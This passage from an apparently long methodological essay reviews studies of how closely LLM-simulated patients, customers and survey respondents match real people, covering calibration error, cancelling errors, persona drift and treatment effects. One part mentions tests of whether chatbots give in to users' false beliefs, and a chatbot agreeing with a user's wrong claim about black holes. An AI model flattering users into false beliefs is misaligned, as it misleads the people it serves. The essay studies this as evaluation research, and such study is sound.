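The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and instructed it to use lay language and not to invent symptoms. It had ten conversations for each combination of chatbot and scenario, 300 in all.

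| | People using a chatbot | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | 57.3% |

The simulation was clearly too optimistic, but it could still be useful if it showed which scenarios are difficult. Bean and colleagues therefore also checked whether people did better on the scenarios where simulated patients did better. This is a more severe test than comparing averages, because a simulator could get the average right by luck but is unlikely to get ten scenarios right that way.

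For the course of action, each 10-point increase in the simulated patients' percentage accuracy was associated with an increase of only 2 to 3.3 points in people's accuracy, depending on the chatbot. This relationship is weak partly because the simulated patients were so consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they were right either every time or never. If people were right 65% of the time on the scenarios where simulated patients always succeeded, and 25% where they always failed, the simulation would perfectly separate the scenarios people found easier from those they found harder, but the increase in people's accuracy would still be only 4 points. For naming conditions, the simulated scores had no relationship at all with the human ones, so this explanation does not apply.

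The transcripts suggest why people did worse. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them and found that 16 people had left out important information in their first message, and only 7 of the 16 mentioned further symptoms later. Even a small omission could change the model's advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which together suggest bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to the one who also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

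People also had trouble using good advice. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so roughly half of the people who saw one must have left it out of their answer. About 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 39% of the ones that people then listed, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones. GPT-4o has a lot of medical knowledge even when its instructions say otherwise, so this choice was probably easier for it.

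The simulation has some limits as a test of the method, because the team added it after preregistering the human study and used one model from 2024 with one fairly simple prompt. Newer models may be better at following instructions to act like a layperson, but they also have more medical knowledge, so they could recognise good advice even more easily.

### The customers in τ-bench

τ-bench consists of 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but to exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The customer-service system can look up orders and change them, and has to follow the shop's policies. A program then checks the database.

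Zhou and colleagues had three groups of people play the customer in all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations, and had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the customer-service system throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching almost 78% with some.

The researchers looked for the reasons in four kinds of behaviour: communication style, how customers give information, how they ask for or express clarification, and how they react to errors. GPT-4o differed from people in several of these:

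| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change strategy or make an alternative request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In a task about returning an air purifier, the system asked for a name and postcode, plus the order number if the customer had it. A real participant replied with just the name and postcode. When the system asked which order it was, the participant wasn't sure, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, replied in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. People sometimes called a refusal ridiculous, while simulated customers tended to politely suggest trying something else.

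Zhou and colleagues combine these differences into an index from 0 to 100. If M is how often a simulator does something and H is how often people do it, the simulator's score for that behaviour is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness (2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 0.48) and only 7 for short messages. Averaging the scores for individual behaviours within each of the four kinds gives four numbers. A fifth measures how closely the simulator's answers to a questionnaire about the service matched people's.

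The sixth is based on calibration error. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and took the gap between the success rates with simulated customers and with people in each group:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |s_b − h_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the success rates with simulated customers and with people. A calibration error of 0.10 means that the two rates differ by 10 percentage points on average. The index is the average of six numbers, the sixth of which is 100 × (1 − calibration error).

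The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Zhou and colleagues also scored the groups of people against one another and got 92.7. Without this human score, nobody could tell whether 76.0 was a poor result or about as close as two groups of people get.

The study is a fairly severe test of whether simulated customers write like people, since it covers many behaviours and a simulator would be unlikely to get them all right by chance. The overall index is harder to interpret. Its formula uses ratios, so small differences in rare behaviours count heavily. A simulator that shows emotion in 0.7% of messages when people do so in 1.3% scores 70 for that behaviour, while one that does something 60% of the time when people do it 50% of the time scores 91. The researchers detected most of these behaviours by searching for particular words, so a message can count as a reaction to an error when no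 error has occurred.

A simulator can also do well on one part of the index and badly on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as one group of people had when compared with the others, but its index was only 60.3 because it wrote so differently from people. Its calibration error may have been somewhat lucky, since it was the lowest of the 31 simulators. Still, the result shows that matching people's success rates is not a severe test of realistic behaviour. An evaluator who only wanted GPT-5.2's success rate on these tasks could reasonably have used this simulator, but she would have had little reason to trust it with a different system.

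The success rates are also questionable because people often disagreed with the program about what counts as success. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. For example, some customers requested something that policy didn't allow, and the program can't distinguish a correct refusal from a completed request. So even a simulator with no calibration error would predict how the program scores a conversation, not whether customers felt the system had helped them.

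Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct the behaviour by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated at errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The experiment was small, and a better prompt might work, but correcting known faults doesn't necessarily make a simulated customer more realistic.

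### How opposite errors cancel

Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, and their results show that an average can mislead. They started with retail tasks that GPT-4o had attempted five times each, playing both the customer and the customer-service system. They chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by construction. Participants in the United States then attempted the tasks with the same system, which succeeded 45.2% of the time.

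On the hardest tasks, where the system had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. The calibration error was 15.1 points, although the difference of 4.8 percentage points seems quite good.

These figures are enough to work out roughly how much cancelled. The six groups of tasks have about equal weight, so the six gaps add up to 6 × 15.1, or about 91 points, if we ignore their direction. If we subtract the gaps in one direction from those in the other, they add up to 6 × 4.8, or about 29. The simulated rates must therefore have been too high by about 60 points in total and too low by about 31:

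- 60 + 31 = 91, and 91 / 6 ≈ 15.1
- 60 − 31 = 29, and 29 / 6 ≈ 4.8

The hardest group accounts for nearly all of the 31. Without it, the simulation would have looked far too optimistic. Among white participants who spoke Standard American English, the errors almost completely cancelled out. The system succeeded with 50.6% of them, close to the simulated 50%, but the calibration error was still 11.7 points.

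A developer who looked only at the average might conclude that the simulation was accurate and use it to decide which tasks needed work. She would then spend too much time on the hardest tasks and too little on the moderate ones. The average would also change with the mix of tasks. If real customers brought only moderate ones like those in the 60% group, the simulation would be 21 points too high.

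However, Seshadri and colleagues' results probably exaggerate the errors at the extremes, because they sorted the tasks by difficulty using the same simulations they compared with people. In the hardest group, the simulated success rate was 0%, so it could only be too low. With only five attempts per task, a task on which the system would succeed 30% of the time with simulated customers has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing every time and landing in that group. More simulations of that task would probably have raised its success rate towards 30%, with no people involved. The researchers could have avoided this by running new simulations after sorting the tasks and comparing people with those. The gap on the moderate tasks is better evidence, because the simulated rate there could have been either too high or too low.

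The study's most important results concern who the people were. The researchers recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English in the United States, along with younger adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria:

| Group | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
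| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The differences in success rates between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the American dialects was too large for that. Among people aged 55 and over, it reached almost 19 points. The analysis took account of age, education and experience with AI, but the study can't fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the two groups. Whatever the cause, nothing in the results from simulated customers suggested that the system would serve one group so much worse than another.

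Simple changes to the prompt had mixed effects. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite, its success rate fell to 46.7%, closer to the American average. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city made it more like Indian participants and less like Kenyan ones.

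Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers to the customer-service system alone, compared with 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually the cause, for example by misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it. A company that relied on the simulation would mostly find mistakes in how its system carries out requests, and might never learn that the system needs to handle confused customers better.

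### When people have nothing at stake

The participants in these studies are standing in for real users. Nobody in the study by Bean and colleagues had a headache, and nobody in τ-bench had lost money. Even if a simulated customer matched a paid participant perfectly, an evaluator would still need an argument that the participant behaves like a customer who wants a refund. A paid participant might be more patient than a real customer, because finishing the task is the job, or less careful, because a wrong answer has no consequences for them.

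A paid participant who is told to book a flight also can't decide that she doesn't want to go. Chen (2026) argues in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that comparisons with paid participants therefore overlook one of the most important things real customers do, which is lose interest. He used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them.

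At up to three points in each of 374 conversations, a simulator was given the conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. Another language model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than the real ones for parents who later paid, but 0.40 higher for those who didn't. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. Among parents who didn't pay, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones.

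Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. The average error almost disappeared, but the simulated messages were now 0.19 too low for parents who later paid and still 0.10 too high for those who didn't. He concludes that prompting merely moves the error from one group to the other.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the simulator had no way to determine which parents would later pay. Suppose that a group of parents have had identical conversations so far, and that half of them will pay. Their next messages average 2.3, while the other parents' average 2.0. A perfect simulator would produce both kinds of message in the right proportions, so its messages would average 2.15. It would appear 0.15 too low for the parents who pay and 0.15 too high for those who don't, which is close to what Chen found after changing the prompt. Since a perfect simulator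 would also fail this test, the result can't show that prompting doesn't work.

The simpler finding still holds, since without the extra instruction the simulated parents were too interested on average. But every comparison uses a message that a real parent sent, so despite its title, the study can't show how often a simulated parent would have kept writing after a real one had stopped.

Huang's study of pushback also used people with their own reasons for writing, since it compared simulators with real users in WildChat. Each simulator read the same conversation as the real user and wrote the next message. GPT-6 Luna was the one that pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements, but the simulators also differed greatly in how often they pushed back overall:

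| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude results come from only about 200 conversations, in which real users pushed back at rates similar to those in the table. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, or slightly more, but pushed back more than twice as often. A chatbot tested with either model would therefore face far more resistance than it would from real users. An evaluator would need to check the overall rate to detect this, and also the difference between the two situations to notice that Luna treats them alike.

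Luna seems to push back mainly when the chatbot endorses a false claim. It pushed back after 16.2% of endorsements when a judge model rated the endorsed claim correct, and after 58.1% when the judge rated it incorrect. For real users, the figures were 7.2% and 12.2%. In one conversation, the user had argued that nothing ever really falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, which was supposed to be playing the person who believed it, explained why the argument was mistaken. This could be a serious fault in tests of whether a chatbot gives in to a user's false beliefs, since the simulated user may abandon them first.

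The finding that Luna makes no distinction also depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of its messages said that the chatbot had misunderstood the request, as in "I meant ...", which Huang counted separately. Some of these were disguised ways of insisting. If a share f of all such messages is really pushback, the gap between Luna's sensitivity and that of real users becomes

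0.148f − 0.122

With f at 0.5, Luna's sensitivity is still about 5 percentage points too low, and the gap would close only if f were about 0.82. A language model classified about half of a sample of 40 Luna messages as insisting, so Luna probably does respond too little to disagreement, but by less than the headline figures indicate.

Comparisons with real conversations also have drawbacks. The chatbot's disagreement wasn't randomly assigned, so the users it challenged may differ from those it agreed with. Language models also assigned all the labels in Huang's study, and the main judge was the same model as one of the simulators. Studies with paid participants can control such things, but the participants may behave less like real users. The two kinds of study have different weaknesses, so it is encouraging that both find default simulators too cooperative in sales and customer service.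 But Huang's simulators mostly push back too much, so evaluators can't simply assume that simulators are always too cooperative and correct for that.

None of these comparisons involved people in a mental-health crisis, who have more at stake than anyone in the studies so far.

### Accurate rankings and inaccurate rates

Some comparisons have gone better for simulated users. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked with four versions of a chatbot and ranked them. The versions were a standard model, a model with a prompt describing the person, a model trained on many people's preferences together, and a model trained on those preferences with extra information about each individual. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using the person's demographics and descriptions of their own values and of how they wanted AI to behave.

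The simulated participants ranked the four chatbot versions in the same overall order as the real participants, and the two groups' estimated strength of preference for each version correlated at 0.98. In a variant of the test, GPT-4o read the real participants' conversations instead of having its own. The correlation was 0.99, although GPT-4o swapped the top two versions, which people had rated almost equally.

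This is a success, and a developer choosing between these chatbots could have saved a lot of money. But it was not a very severe test, because there were only four chatbots and the order of preference largely followed the length of their replies. Opening replies averaged about 355 characters for the two chatbots with preference training, 306 for the standard model and 262 for the one with a personal prompt. A simulator that only preferred longer replies would have got the order almost right. Kirk and colleagues found that people and simulated participants both preferred longer replies, so the simulation reproduced one real human tendency. The result doesn't show that it would have correctly ranked four chatbots with replies of equal length.

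The simulation did much worse at predicting individuals. It picked the participant's favourite chatbot in 32.3% of cases when it had its own conversations and in 40.1% when it read the real ones, compared with 25% for guessing. People aren't perfectly consistent either, so the right benchmark is 68.8%, the share of cases in which the chatbot they ranked first was also the one they had rated highest. The simulation is still far below that. Predicting individuals may not matter for choosing a chatbot that most people like, but it matters for testing personalisation, which simulated users in this field are often used for.

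*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) warns about impressive correlations. It repeats an earlier study, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI system's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The earlier study had published 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subject areas and three levels of expressed certainty.

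The 15 reliance rates for Qwen 72B, an openly available model, had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human rates but differed from them by 31 percentage points on average. When the system sounded certain about a question of law, people relied on it 83.3% of the time and Qwen 72B 1.8%. The correlation was high mainly because both relied more on answers that sounded certain. Predicting the average human rate at each level of certainty, regardless of subject area, would have given a correlation of 0.94.

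Whether the models captured the differences between subjects is a more severe test, because the obvious effect of certainty no longer helps. Wang and Hu calculated the average error in these differences and compared it with two useful reference points:

| Source of the estimate | Average error in differences between subjects |
|---|---|
| Repeating the study with 50 more people (expected) | 3.5 points |
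| Assuming that the subject makes no difference | 4.6 points |
| Mistral Small | 8.3 points |
| Qwen 72B | 19.6 points |

No model did better than the assumption that the subject makes no difference. The smallest one, Qwen 0.5B, equalled it, but only by choosing to look up every answer. Of the others, Mistral Small had the lowest error. However, the human differences were small, so the assumption of no difference was hard to beat. The reference point for repeating the study is also only an estimate, because the original study didn't publish individual choices and Wang and Hu had to treat all the choices as independent. They tested no frontier models, and choosing between two options is in some ways easier to simulate than a conversation.

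Both studies fit a pattern in the other comparisons. Simulated users can get an ordering right when something obvious drives it, such as the length of a reply or how confident it sounds, and still get the rates badly wrong. A correct ordering would be enough for some purposes. But evaluators often want to know about differences that aren't obvious, and these tests provide much less support for using simulated users to study those.

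### Whether stronger models make better simulated users

It would be natural to expect these problems to fade as language models improve. A more capable model should understand the persona better, follow instructions more closely and know more about how people behave. The 31 simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested give the broadest evidence on this, and improvement is clear in only one of the three main company families:

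| Family | Index for successive models |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5-turbo 62.1, GPT-4o 71.2, GPT-5 72.4, GPT-5.1 73.5 |
| Gemini | 2.0 Flash 74.7, 2.5 Flash 61.9, 3 Pro 67.6, 3.1 Pro 61.7 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku 61.8, 3.5 Sonnet 66.0, Sonnet 4 62.0, Opus 4 59.2 |

The models in each row differ in size as well as age, so comparing them isn't a clean test of progress. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more capable than Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet it scored 13 points lower as a simulated customer. The simulators ranked in largely the same order when the researchers used a different customer-service system, so the low scores probably aren't specific to interactions with GPT-5.2.

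A model clearly has to be somewhat capable to simulate users well. GPT-3.5-turbo had by far the largest calibration error, 0.339. Four small models trained specifically to simulate users or write like people also did poorly, with indexes from 46.9 to 67.2. One sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent instead of acting as the user. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the complicated instructions. A larger model with similar training might do much better, but the study didn't include one.

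Beyond that point, a more capable model can be more realistic in one respect and less realistic in another. In the study by Wang and Hu, going from Qwen 7B to Qwen 72B reduced the average error in the rates from 43.5 to 30.9 points, but raised the error in the differences between subjects from 9.1 to 19.6. In Huang's study, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 pushed back far too often, while the smaller and older Haiku 4.5 was closer to real users in both situations. In the study by Park and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 also made the simulated people more realistic in some respects and less realistic in others.

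This makes sense if the remaining errors come mostly from models' assistant habits, because a model that has become better at writing clearly and getting facts right must depart further from its usual behavior to play a confused patient. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and training on human conversations could have the opposite effect on a capable model. The models in these comparisons are also all older than the strongest models released in late 2026, which could be better simulators.

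For now, the best model for simulating users depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. On τ-bench, GPT-5.1 reacted to errors more like people than GPT-4o did, scoring 88.1 against 72.4. But its calibration error was 0.172, compared with 0.096 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o would have been the better choice for getting a realistic success rate.

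## Whether simulated users react to a change as people do

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with people on the same customer-service system. Developers often want to know how users will react to something no user has encountered yet, such as a new model, a warning or a stricter rule for refusing requests. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) describes growing interest in replacing people with language models in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product.

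An A/B test measures the difference between two versions, and a simulator can be nearly right about each version but badly wrong about the difference. Suppose 25% of people follow a chatbot's poor advice, but only 15% do when the chatbot adds a warning. One simulator gives 23% and 20%. Both figures are within 5 points of the true ones, but the warning appears to reduce the rate by 3 points instead of 10. Another simulator gives 45% and 35%. Both figures are 20 points too high, but the difference between them is exactly right.

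### Accurate answers and inaccurate effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, checked whether simulations that predict people's answers well also predict treatment effects well. They used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, which tested 11 ways of influencing people's views and behaviour on climate change against a control group. Three small language models received each participant's profile and the material the participant had seen. The models then predicted the participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and effort on a task that got trees planted, all on 100-point scales.

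| Method | Average error in a person's answers | Average error in the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regression on human answers | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to human answers. Still, someone who looked only at the first column would have thought the two methods were about equally good.

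Li and Ji then chose prompts by how well they predicted the answers of people in the control group, as a developer without experimental results would have to. The most accurate prompt included the answers of six similar people. It made the predicted effects less accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome, even though the six people came from the same experimental condition as the person being simulated. Another prompt had the model reason from the person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation. It didn't consistently improve the predicted answers, but it made the predicted effects more accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations.

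The models did especially badly on behaviour. Among real people, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with effort on the tree-planting task. Among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39, so the simulation seems to overstate how much people act on their beliefs. A simulated patient with the same fault might agree with a chatbot's advice to see a doctor and then go, when many real patients would agree but stay at home.

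### When the change also changes the user

A simulated user can also react wrongly because the change alters which person the model imagines. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. The persona contains only the man's age and sex, so the model fills in the rest from the conversation. It may write the first coach's client as a serious athlete and the second's as someone who rarely exercises. If the second client is more satisfied, the second coach may be better, or that client may be easier to please.

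This can't happen in a randomised trial with people, because each participant is already athletic or not before meeting a coach. But language models learn from text about people who weren't randomly assigned. Someone who receives technical training advice is probably keen on sport, so a model can reasonably infer this from the conversation. The inference helps the model write a coherent conversation, but it invalidates the comparison between the coaches.

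Lin and colleagues express the problem as a formula. Let L be the persona, A the condition, X the type of user and Y the outcome. For a finite number of types, the average simulated outcome in condition a is

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] · P(X = x | A = a, L)

The first term is how users of type x respond, and the second is the share of users of that type. In a randomised trial that share would be P(X = x | L) in both conditions, but in the simulation it can depend on a.

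Suppose cautious users accept a chatbot's advice 10% of the time and others accept it 40% of the time. A company rewords the chatbot's introduction, and the change has no effect on real users. With the old wording, the LLM simulates a cautious user half the time, so the acceptance rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. If the new wording raises the share of cautious users to 70%, the rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%. The company would wrongly conclude that the new wording makes people less likely to accept advice.

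The same shift can hide a real effect. If the new wording made everyone 6 percentage points more likely to accept advice, the simulated rate would be 0.7 × 16% + 0.3 × 46% = 25%, and the company would see no change. Running more simulations wouldn't help in either case, and the identical personas the company has already given both groups don't help either.

The problem could be serious in mental-health tests. Suppose a persona describes only a 19-year-old student who sleeps badly, and one chatbot suggests a bedtime routine while another asks whether she has thought about suicide. The question may lead the model to invent suicidal thoughts, whereas a real student may reveal thoughts she already had. VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, reduces this danger by fixing each persona's level of risk in advance, although other traits could still change.

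Lin and colleagues treat this as a failure of internal validity. Whether it is one in Winsberg's sense depends on what counts as the stand-in. The fall from 25% to 19% is correct as a description of what the language model writes, but wrong as a measure of how the new wording affects a fixed group of simulated users, which is what the company wanted to know.

### Detecting and reducing the drift

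To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something that the change could not alter in a real person, such as race or citizenship. They then compare the answers in the two conditions using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

Here z is a possible answer. The distance is 0 if each answer is equally common in both conditions and 1 if no answer occurs in both. If the company in the example could ask whether each user was cautious, the distance would be ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

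The team tested six models with personas that specified only age and sex. In a survey test, the simulated user read a statement for or against making border security a priority and then answered a question about illegal immigration. In two other tests, a chatbot discussed a book or film favourably or unfavourably, and the simulated user then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. The answers to the control questions differed substantially between conditions for most models.

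Some of this difference is chance. If a simulated user answered a yes-or-no question at random, 30 runs in each condition would give an average distance of about 0.10 without any drift. Gemini 3 Flash had only five runs per condition, which would give about 0.25. Some control questions are also doubtful. Political ideology is a worse choice than race or citizenship, because a statement about border security might really change how a person describes their ideology.

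The proposed remedy is to hold more of the user's traits constant across conditions. The researchers ask simulated users in both conditions about another trait, pick one of the pooled answers at random, and add it to the persona in both conditions. They rerun the experiment and repeat the process until the distance is small enough. In the example, pooling the two groups would make 60% of users cautious under both wordings. The acceptance rate would be 22% under each, so the company would correctly find no effect. But if half of real users are cautious, that rate would now be 3 points too low.

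Adding region, income, education and marital status sometimes increased the drift in the survey test. Religion and questions closely related to the topic usually reduced it. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled. This change in the effects is probably better evidence of drift than the distances are, because a more detailed persona also makes answers more predictable, which reduces chance differences. Lin and colleagues don't claim to remove all the bias, and they warn that each added trait may narrow the range of people the model simulates.

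They also suggest that more capable models may drift more, because they infer more from context. In the film test, the two weakest models drifted very little. But one of them, Gemma 3 4B, drifted more than any other model in the survey test, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

### Meeting an unhelpful assistant

A more direct test is to change the system for both people and simulated users and compare their reactions. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) did this at Google in *ConvApparel*. Their 897 paid participants had 4,146 conversations about clothes with a shopping assistant. About a fifth of the tasks, chosen at random, went to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched poorly. Participants who got this assistant reported more frustration and less satisfaction.

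The researchers call their method "counterfactual validation". They build a simulator using only conversations with the good assistant, have it talk to the bad assistant, and compare its behaviour with that of people who used the bad one. They tried this with two simulators, one that received three similar human conversations as examples at every turn and one that was a Gemini model they had trained further on human conversations. A third simulator had only written instructions, including permission to leave if it got too annoyed.

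The table gives the distance between simulated users and people with the bad assistant, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap:

| Behaviour | Instructions only | Examples | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Number of words | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Stating a preference | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
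| Greeting or thanking | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

In *ConvApparel*, Google's announcement of the work, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the simulator given only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The other two simulators became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. This is encouraging because neither had any examples of people dealing with the bad assistant.

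However, these distances don't isolate the reaction to the bad assistant. The simulator with only instructions was already at 0.791 for the number of turns with the good assistant, so most of its 0.872 with the bad one was there before the change. A better measure would compare how much each simulator changed between assistants with how much people changed. The trained simulator also came closer to people on 8 of 11 measures when it had learned only from the good assistant than when its training data included both, which is odd because more relevant data should have helped. Meshi and colleagues write that examples generalised better than further training, but training did better on 8 of the 11 measures in their own table.

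A language model rated how frustrated the simulated users were, but when it rated human conversations, its ratings agreed only weakly with the participants' own reports. Human readers did no better, so frustration may be hard to see in a transcript. A classifier that the team trained to spot simulated conversations recognised nearly all of them, so a simulated user can apparently react in the right direction while still sounding artificial.

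The study covers one subject and one kind of bad assistant, and a dangerous chatbot may be bad in a very different way. Someone with a delusion might like a chatbot that encourages it, so a simulator that correctly becomes annoyed with a useless shopping assistant could still react wrongly to a flattering chatbot.

### Effects that disappear or reverse

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, turned 15 studies of people into 30 tests and ran them on twelve models. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. Eleven of the tests concern behaviour, and nearly all of these compare what people do in two conditions.

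In one of the original studies, people disclosed more on a questionnaire that looked like a casual quiz than on one that looked professional. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced this effect when its personas contained only demographics. When the personas also described how each person behaves in this kind of situation, the effect reversed. The simulated users trusted the professional page and were suspicious of the quiz. One objected, "I don't know who's asking these questions".

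The scoring formula reveals how large the reversal was. Let r be the rate of the behaviour in one condition divided by the rate in the other, arranged so that r is above 1 when the effect has the same direction as in people. Then

score = 50r, if r is between 0 and 1

score = 50 + 50 · ln(r) / ln(100), if r is between 1 and 100

The demographic personas scored 76.14, meaning the simulated users disclosed about 11 times as often on the casual page. The detailed personas scored 1.05, meaning they disclosed only about 2% as often there. A developer without human results could have concluded that the casual page increased or reduced disclosure, depending on the persona.

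Another test measured whether people give real information more often when a website links to its privacy policy. Simulated users whose personas described their general attitude to privacy gave false information almost every time, with or without the link. With detailed personas written for the situation, all 100 gave false information without the link and only 21 did with it. The detailed personas worked better in this test, so there is no simple rule about which kind to use.

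Some simulations also reversed the "control paradox", in which people disclose more when they can decide what gets published. That result is less certain, because the paper's description of the score seems to swap the two conditions.

The average scores make the simulated users look more accurate than they are. Simulated users who ignored a change completely would have r = 1 and score 50, only slightly below the median of 51.5 on the behaviour tests. The formula also doesn't account for how large the effect was in people, so a greatly exaggerated effect scores higher than an accurate one. A score of 95 requires a behaviour to be about 63 times as common in one condition as in the other.

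### When ignoring the change would also pass

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, offer a way to spot this problem before running a simulation. Researchers often accept a simulated effect if they can show that it differs from the human effect by less than some margin δ. If the human effect is b, with a standard error of s, a simulator that always predicts no effect will pass whenever

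|b| + 1.645s < δ

For example, researchers in one experiment told Americans that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. This changed their intention to speak out about global warming by only 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. The left side of the inequality is therefore 0.053, well below the margin of 0.10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed with an effect of 0.028, but a simulator that ignored the message would also have passed.

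The message did change what people believed about other Americans' views, by 0.351 standard deviations. The beliefs of Sonnet's simulated people changed by only 0.065, about a fifth as much. As with the real people, those who had underestimated support the most changed their beliefs the most. Simulated people in the study by Park and colleagues instead exaggerated the effects of experiments several times over. Because simulated effects can also be too small, as Sonnet's were, an evaluator can't correct them by assuming they are always too large.

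Shao and colleagues also rechecked GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. GPT-4 passed 58 of them at a margin of 0.20, but predicting no effect would also have passed 42 of those 58. The other 16 passes came from the 84 comparisons where predicting no effect would have failed. These 16 are evidence that GPT-4 predicted something about people's reactions, because an unresponsive simulator with the same amount of noise would be expected to pass only about 1.6 of the 84.

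Simulated users can also do so well without help that they have little room to improve. In a group exercise, an AI facilitator helped people bring up an average of 2.9 more facts out of 30. Groups simulated by Sonnet already brought up 27.24 facts without a facilitator, so they could gain at most 2.76. Tests of medical chatbots could have the same problem. If simulated patients mention all their symptoms unprompted, a chatbot that asks better questions will seem no better than one that asks none.

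### Expecting principles to hold in a new condition

According to Winsberg, trust in a simulation of something new depends on whether the principles behind it still hold. Physicists trust artificial viscosity in new flows partly because the conservation laws still hold there. For simulated users, the main principle is that a language model given a persona will write roughly what that person would write. Tests with a changed system check whether this is still true when the person faces something different.

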